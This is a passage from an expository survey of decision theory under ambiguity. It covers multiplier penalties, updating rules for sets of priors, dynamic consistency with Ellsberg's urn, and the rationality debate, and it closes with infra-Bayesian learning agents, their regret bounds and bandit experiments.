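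Fear of misspecification still changes how well the researcher expects to do. In the trial, if half the participants in each group recover, the squared error multiplied by the sample size averages 1 under the model. The penalised worst case is 1.12 when λ is 10 and 1.39 when λ is 4. When λ is 2 or below, it is infinite for every estimator, so the researcher cannot use the criterion to choose among them.

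The best estimator can change when the researcher trusts some features of the data more than others. Economists who doubt a model often estimate it from a few averages that they trust and ignore its other predictions. Andrews and colleagues found that this is generally wasteful unless the fear of misspecification is extreme. If the researcher trusts only the expected values of those averages, maximum likelihood is still best. If she also trusts their variances or higher moments, the best estimate is the maximum likelihood estimate plus an adjustment proportional to the gap between the trusted averages and their predicted values.

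These results are reassuring only about small errors in the model. The relative entropy between two models of independent observations grows in proportion to the sample size. If the model predicts a recovery rate of 50% and the true rate is 51%, the relative entropy is about 2 for 10,000 participants and 200 for a million. With a fixed λ, a researcher with a million participants therefore gives almost no weight to a bias of one percentage point, even though that bias is much larger than the random error. A larger sample is no reason to worry less about unrepresentative participants, so for this purpose a fixed bound on the possible bias seems better than a fixed λ.

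### Choosing the set or the penalty

All these criteria leave the agent to choose something: a set, a weight, a penalty or a prior. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) counts the freedom to adjust α as an advantage. A critic can object that it lets people obtain whatever answer they want. For the multiplier expert who can't toss a coin, λ alone decides whether to sign:

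| λ | Value of naming red | Probability of red in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.93 | almost 100% |
| 1 | −0.36 | 95% |
| 2.08 | 0 | 81% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 57% |
| No limit | 0.5 | 50% |

The last column gives the distribution that attains the minimum, which makes λ easier to judge. Macroeconomists often choose λ by asking how reliably the available data could distinguish this distribution from the reference model. Suppose the expert has seen ten earlier draws, with replacement, and the two distributions were equally likely beforehand. Picking whichever fits the draws better would be wrong about 3% of the time for λ = 1 and about 40% of the time for λ = 10. By this standard, an expert with λ = 1 is too fearful, since ten draws would probably have revealed such a large error in the reference model. An expert with λ = 10 names a colour.

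This method needs data. Without any, an expert can't distinguish one distribution from another, so the method sets no lower limit on λ. As λ approaches zero, the expert returns to the strict worst case.

One can instead infer the parameters from an agent's choices. Hashidate showed that λ and ξ can be identified separately using acts with different mixtures of the two kinds of uncertainty, which answers a question Hansen and Sargent had left open. Simple experiments may not be enough, though. Economists had used alpha-maxmin and Ellsberg's three-colour urn to measure how much people differ in their aversion to ambiguity. Ravanelli and Svindland pointed out that differences in the size of people's sets of probabilities would explain the same choices, since only two of the three colours have unknown probabilities. Even a perfect measurement of an agent's caution would not determine how cautious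 they should be.

Andrews and colleagues looked for estimators that work well when λ is unknown. For one unknown parameter, one trusted average and squared errors, they found that two simple families of rules adapt to different levels of fear nearly as well as far more flexible rules. A researcher can also report the λ at which the decision changes, such as 2.08 in the table, and let readers judge whether that much fear is reasonable.

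The objection is strongest when a small change in the parameter would reverse the decision, and it has no force when every value leads to the same decision. For example, maximum likelihood is the best unrestricted estimator in large samples for every λ at which the criterion can rank estimators. Likewise, an expert who trusts the coin's odds signs the one-draw contract regardless of the set, the penalty or the prior. Only an expert who doubts those odds has to decide how cautious to be.

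## Learning and planning with a set of possible processes

The tester's contract requires one choice before any data arrive. An investor or a robot keeps choosing as observations come in, and can use earlier observations to make better choices later. An agent with a single prior does this by applying Bayes' rule, but an agent with a set of priors can use the data in several ways, each with a drawback that a single prior avoids.

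### Updating every prior or only the best

Suppose an agent with the set of priors *C* learns that event *B* has occurred. Under full Bayesian updating, she applies Bayes' rule to every prior and keeps them all:

{*P*(· | *B*) : *P* in *C*}.

Under maximum-likelihood updating, the agent keeps only the priors that gave the observed event *B* the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule to them. Gilboa and Marinacci compare the priors to experts. When the agent updates every prior, all the experts learn from the evidence, but she doesn't consider how well each one predicted it. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she ignores every expert who did even slightly worse than the best.

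Full Bayesian updating and maximum-likelihood updating are both extreme. Suppose someone draws balls with replacement from an urn, and the agent has three priors, which put probability 1 on a share of red balls of 10%, 50% and 90% respectively. After nine red balls in ten draws, full Bayesian updating leaves her three forecasts unchanged, because no evidence can shift a prior that puts all its probability on one share. Under maximum-likelihood updating, a single red ball makes her certain that the share is 90%.

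Epstein and Schneider's *Learning Under Ambiguity* (2007) proposed a compromise. The agent keeps a prior if the probability it gave to the data is at least a fraction α of the highest probability that any prior gave. With α = 0.1, she keeps all three urns after one red ball. After nine red balls in ten draws, she keeps only the 90% urn, because the data are about 40 times less probable under the 50% urn. She retests every prior on all the data after each draw, so a prior she has discarded can come back.

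### Evidence that widens the range

New evidence can also make probabilities less precise. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions. The agent hears only whether the two match, where heads matches red and tails matches black. If a share *q* of the balls is red, then

*P*(heads | match) = ½*q* / (½*q* + ½(1 − *q*)) = *q*.

Before the message, heads had a probability of exactly 1/2. After "match" its probability can be anything from 0 to 1, and so can its probability after "no match", which is 1 − *q*. Statisticians call this dilation. Maximum-likelihood updating doesn't prevent it here, because the probability of "match" is 1/2 whatever the share of red balls.

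The arithmetic is correct because the message links the coin to an urn about which the agent knows nothing, but it makes her choices inconsistent over time. Before the message, a bet that pays 1 on heads has a worst-case value of 0.5, so she prefers it to a sure 0.4. After either message, its worst-case value is 0, so she prefers the sure 0.4, and she knows in advance that she will switch.

### A plan the agent won't carry out

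The same conflict arises with Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. Suppose the agent chooses between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow, and learns whether the ball is yellow before her choice becomes final. If *b* is a prior's probability of black, Bayes' rule gives red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + *b*) when she learns that the ball is not yellow. This probability ranges from 1/3, if there are no yellow balls, to 1, if there are no black ones.

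| What the agent knows | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the draw | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| The ball is yellow | 1 | 1 |
| The ball is not yellow | 1/3 | 0 |

She plans to bet on black or yellow. If she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she switches to red, and if she learns that it is yellow, she doesn't care which bet she holds. This violates dynamic consistency, the principle that if one option will look at least as good as another whatever she learns, it should look at least as good now.

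Under maximum-likelihood updating, she follows this plan but abandons another. "Not yellow" is most likely if the urn has no yellow balls, so she keeps only the prior with *b* = 2/3 and now prefers black (2/3) to red (1/3). But in Ellsberg's other pair of bets, on red alone or black alone, she had planned to choose red and now switches to black.

No updating rule lets her keep both plans if she considers only outcomes that can still occur. Once yellow is ruled out, a bet on red or yellow pays the same as a bet on red, and a bet on black or yellow pays the same as a bet on black. She then faces the same choice in both cases, but Ellsberg's pattern requires opposite answers. An agent can therefore do at most two of three things: show Ellsberg's pattern, stick to her plans, and ignore outcomes that can no longer occur.

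### Rectangular sets

*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider 2002; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2003) keeps dynamic consistency and gives up Ellsberg's pattern where the two conflict. It does this by requiring the set of priors to be rectangular. Each prior consists of probabilities for the next piece of news and conditional probabilities given each possible piece of news. A set is rectangular if one can combine the news probabilities of any prior in the set with the conditional probabilities of any others, using the same or different priors for each piece of news, and the result is always in the set.

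With a rectangular set, the agent can work backwards from the last period. If *c*ₜ is her consumption in period *t* and β her discount factor, the value of a plan is

*V*ₜ = min *E*ₚ[*u*(*c*ₜ) + β*V*ₜ₊₁],

where the minimum runs over the set of probabilities *p* for the next observation, given the data so far. The worst case for the whole plan is then made up of the worst cases at each step, so a choice that was best in the plan is still best when the time comes. Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms after every record is dynamically consistent exactly when her set is rectangular and she updates every prior by Bayes' rule. Gilboa and Marinacci add that for rectangular sets, full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating give the same result.

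To apply this to Ellsberg's urn, the agent has to enlarge her set of priors. The probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each range from 1/3 to 1. In the original set, the higher one is, the lower the other, and their product, the probability of red, is always 1/3. The rectangular set allows every combination of the two values, so the probability of red can be anywhere from 1/9 to 1.

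A bet on red or yellow is still worth 1/3, but a bet on black or yellow falls from 2/3 to 0, because the enlarged set allows the ball to be red for certain. The agent no longer reverses her plan, since she prefers red or yellow from the start. But she now treats a bet with a known two-thirds chance of winning as worthless. The ranking also flips in Epstein and Schneider's milder version, where *b* runs from 1/6 to 1/2. Enlarging that set lowers the value of black or yellow from 2/3 to 4/9, just below the 1/2 for red or yellow.

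They accept that this makes dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. Much depends on the order in which the agent receives information. If she first learned whether the ball was red, her original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is known and does not help to predict the split between black and yellow. Her choices would then still follow Ellsberg's pattern.

For many economic problems, a rectangular set is the natural starting point. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by one in each period, where the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in some range, such as 40% to 60%, whatever happened before. The set then already contains every combination of one-step probabilities, so it doesn't need to be enlarged. They also distinguish the processes that an agent thinks possible from the set she uses to choose, which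 may be larger so that she can plan consistently. For example, nobody who has read the description of Ellsberg's urn believes that it holds only red balls, even though the enlarged set includes that case.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed another approach, which Gilboa and Marinacci describe. Their agent keeps Ellsberg's pattern of preferences and sticks to her plans, but her update depends on the choice she had planned. In the urn example, the same news could lead her to keep only the priors with *b* of at least 1/3 if she had planned to bet on black or yellow, and only those with *b* of at most 1/3 if she had planned to bet on red.

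### When ambiguity fades

Epstein and Schneider show that an agent's ambiguity may or may not eventually disappear as she keeps observing, depending on whether the unknown part of the process stays the same. They compare three urns, each holding five balls. For each urn, a single toss of a fair coin determines whether one ball, the coin ball, is black or white.

- In the known urn, two of the other four balls are black and two are white.
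- In the fixed urn, the agent knows only that the other four include at least one of each colour.
- In the changing urn, a new administrator replaces those four balls before each draw, again with at least one of each colour. The coin ball keeps its colour.

The table shows the worst-case value of a bet that pays 1 if the next ball is black.

| Data so far | Known urn | Fixed urn | Changing urn |
|---|---|---|---|
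| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One black ball | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| A very long record, 60% black | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

(The 0.33 assumes that the agent hasn't already discarded the theory that only one of the four balls is black, which holds if α is at most 3/7.)

Before any draw, the fixed and changing urns are equivalent. Drawing one black ball gives better evidence about the fixed urn, because its balls stay the same for the next draw. In the long run, the agent learns the composition of the fixed urn and values the bet as if she had always known it. With the changing urn, she learns only that the coin ball is black. She never values that bet above 0.4, because the next urn may still contain just one other black ball.

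In the model, the agent separates a parameter that stays constant from influences that vary in ways she doesn't try to understand. Epstein and Schneider proved that, if the observed frequencies settle down and one parameter value explains them best, she eventually becomes certain of that value, provided that her priors don't rule it out or give it vanishing weight. The ambiguity about the varying influences remains in full. The result requires the test with α, because an agent who never discarded a theory could always explain a 60% frequency of black balls by a white coin ball and an unbroken series of urns in which three of the other balls were black.

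Her ambiguity about the constant part can grow as she learns. For the changing urn, she starts with a single probability of 1/2 that the coin ball is black. After five draws, three of them black, her probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.8 when α = 0.1. A long run of black balls narrows this range, but a white ball after such a run widens it again.

Epstein and Schneider apply the model to an investor who estimates the mean return on US stocks. Her range for the mean monthly return extends on either side of the average so far by

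λ + σ√(−2 log α)/√*t*,

where *t* is the number of months observed, σ is the monthly standard deviation, about 5.5%, and λ is the part she can never learn. With α = 0.1, the second term is about 1.1 percentage points after ten years and still 0.4 after 79 years, the length of their data. As it shrinks, she becomes more willing to hold stocks. In their benchmark, a Bayesian investor with logarithmic utility holds the same share of stocks for a given average return, however many years of data lie behind it.

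The model has no full axiomatic basis, as they acknowledge. The agent also has to decide in advance which features she can learn. A Bayesian makes the same decision when she assumes that all draws come from a single urn, but her model cannot represent doubt about that assumption.

### Are such agents rational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, concluded from cases like these that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. They borrowed Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains what it involves. They argued that people who defend their choice of bets on a single draw would be embarrassed by what the same preferences lead to when information arrives over time.

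An agent who doesn't foresee her change of mind would pay a small fee to hold the bet on black or yellow instead of red or yellow, and a second fee to switch back after hearing "not yellow". She would have been better off, whatever ball was drawn, if she had taken red or yellow in the first place. An agent who does foresee the change may avoid information. In the example with the matching coin, she expects to end up with the sure 0.4 if she hears the message and values her bet at 0.5 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to 0.1 to avoid hearing it.

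An agent who always keeps to her plan has a different problem, because her choices can depend on money she has already spent. Suppose she can buy an extra prize that she receives if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black. With Ellsberg's preferences, she plans to bet on black if she has bought the prize and on red if she hasn't. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, she can no longer win the prize or recover its price, yet her bet still depends on whether she bought it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compared this to the error of letting sunk costs influence a decision.

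One explanation for why people prefer bets with known odds in Ellsberg's problems is that they are applying a habit from daily life. There, an opponent often controls the unknown odds, so avoiding such bets is sensible, and people stay cautious even in experiments where nobody is working against them. The results of an experiment with bouncing rubber balls fit this explanation as well as they fit a real dislike of ambiguity.

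Siniscalchi (2009) replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these oddities come from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In this account, information has value for an ambiguity-averse agent too, but receiving it can leave her unable to commit to a plan. In the coin example, the message doesn't help her predict the coin, and hearing it would tempt her to abandon a bet she valued. She would have no reason to avoid the message if she could make the bet final before hearing it.

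The reply explains why an agent might avoid information, and it suggests a remedy in the many cases where people can commit themselves. But the disagreement remains, because an agent with a single prior who follows Bayes' rule never has to choose between free information and commitment. Al-Najjar and Weinstein can still count having to make that choice as a drawback of using a set of priors. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on how bad it would be to pick one prior arbitrarily.

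### Infra-Bayesian agents

Designers of artificial agents face this question when a machine must learn in a world more complicated than any model it can hold. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that the true process is among the agent's hypotheses. A machine whose surroundings include people, other machines and itself can't meet that condition, so its hypotheses will normally be misspecified. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, lets each hypothesis be a set of processes. A hypothesis can then describe the regularities the agent understands and leave the rest open, and the agent judges its options by their worst case across the set.

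The theory has its own updating rule, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, put into a working program. Each element of the agent's set is a pair (*m*, *k*), where *m* assigns weights to the possible outcomes and *k* is a fixed amount. The value of a plan *f* is

min [*m*(*f*) + *k*],

where *m*(*f*) is the sum of the payoffs multiplied by their weights, and the minimum runs over all pairs in the set. When the agent learns that an event has occurred, it sets the weights outside the event to zero without scaling up the others. It then adds to *k* whatever the plan would have earned outside the event.

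In Ellsberg's urn, suppose a prior gives black probability *b*. After the news "not yellow", the weights are 1/3 on red and *b* on black. The amount *k* is 2/3 − *b* if the plan included a prize on yellow, and zero otherwise.

| After "not yellow" | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with a prize on yellow | min (1/3 + 2/3 − *b*) = 1/3 | min (*b* + 2/3 − *b*) = 2/3 |
| Plan without one | 1/3 | min *b* = 0 |

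These are the values from before the news, so the agent carries out both of its plans and keeps Ellsberg's pattern. The full rule also rescales the values, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The agent keeps to its plans by remembering what it could have won on yellow, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein compared to the sunk-cost error. An engineer who wants a machine to follow the plan with the best guarantee may find this acceptable.

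### Regret bounds

A learning agent needs a standard for how fast it should learn. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that takes an action in each of *T* rounds, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each model *M* assigns to every action a convex set of distributions over observations. Nature can pick a different member of the set in every round and can take the agent's past actions into account. Let *v*(*M*) be the highest expected reward per round that any action guarantees under *M*. The agent's regret is then

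max [*T* · *v*(*M*) − expected total reward],

where the maximum runs over all the ways in which nature can behave consistently with *M*.

Under this standard, the agent must do about as well as the best guarantee, rather than the best action in hindsight. Earlier work had shown that, for some problems of this kind, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The agent still benefits from learning under the weaker standard, because several models can be true at once. For instance, one may guarantee 0.4 from some action while a sharper one guarantees 0.6. An agent with low regret for every model will earn close to 0.6 or more per round.

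Appel and Kosoy's algorithm learns which models hold by running an imaginary betting market. Each model has a bettor who makes money whenever the market's forecasts stray too far from what the model allows. The algorithm sets the forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The forecasts can't keep contradicting a true model, because its bettor would eventually have more than all the money in the market. With 1,000 models and a 1% chance of failure, the total error over any number of rounds is at most ln(2 × 1,000/0.01), or about 12.

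When models are sets of distributions rather than single distributions, a forecast can be too optimistic without contradicting a true model. For example, if a true model implies only that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is always 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 never contradicts the model but is too high. The market therefore has an extra, pessimistic bettor who profits whenever the forecasts are too optimistic.

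Kosoy had already proved a regret bound for robust linear bandits, a class of problems in which a few unknown numbers define the model. That bound was proportional to √*T* and to the square of the number of dimensions. Appel and Kosoy proved a bound proportional to the number of dimensions instead of its square. They also considered tasks with *T* episodes of *H* steps, *S* states and *A* actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound is *H*√(*S*³*AT*), while the best earlier one was *H*²(*SAT*²)^(1/3). Under the new bound, cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth takes 100 times as many episodes instead of 1,000 times. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states, so it is better only when there are many episodes. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a fast one can match the √*T* rate.

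### Experiments with bandits

Aryal and colleagues built an agent for much simpler problems, in which the situation never changes and only a few outcomes are possible. Most are two-armed bandits, where the agent repeatedly picks one of two arms and receives a reward of 1 or 0. As a check, they first gave the agent a single prior in four ordinary bandits, and its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

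In the second experiment, an unknown mechanism chose new reward probabilities before every pull, between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4, even if arm 1 had given better rewards many times in a row. The agent is right not to learn here, because nothing links past probabilities to future ones, and an adversary could make arm 1 attractive and then lower its reward as soon as the agent switched. The changing urn is similar, except that it has one ball worth learning about.

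The gain over Bayesian agents in this experiment is less impressive. Aryal and colleagues compared their agent with Bayesians who were certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. A Bayesian who wrongly expects arm 1 to be better can lose up to 0.5 per pull relative to the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent can lose up to 0.3. But they point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted probabilities would pull arm 2 every time, as the infra-Bayesian agent does.

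The third experiment allows some learning. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally yields −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is better, but not to whether the world is risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always pick the action with the highest expected reward.

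| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trap. If so, the misinformed Bayesian keeps pulling the trap until the first catastrophe, which happens within 100 pulls in about 63% of runs. Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a model drawn at random from its beliefs, hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

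The infra-Bayesian agent matched the well-informed Bayesian without knowing how common risky worlds were, but its caution led to high regret in mostly safe worlds. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled it about 99 times out of 100. It quickly learned which arm was better and then avoided that arm as a possible trap. Since the worse arm behaves the same way in safe and risky worlds, pulling it gave the agent no evidence that the better arm was safe. The experiment supports worst-case choice when a catastrophe is plausible and nobody can estimate its probability, but gives it little support when there is a reasonable estimate.

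Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent made the better choice at every level of the predictor's accuracy. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the experiment tested how it evaluates plans, not how it learns or handles ambiguity.

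The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and only problems whose states don't change. Aryal and colleagues also note that its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, much faster than the √*T* growth in the theory. Part of the gap arises because they measure regret against an agent that knows the true world, while Appel and Kosoy measure it against the best guarantee. In the bandit with changing probabilities, always pulling arm 2 can produce regret of up to 0.3 per pull by the first measure and none by the second.
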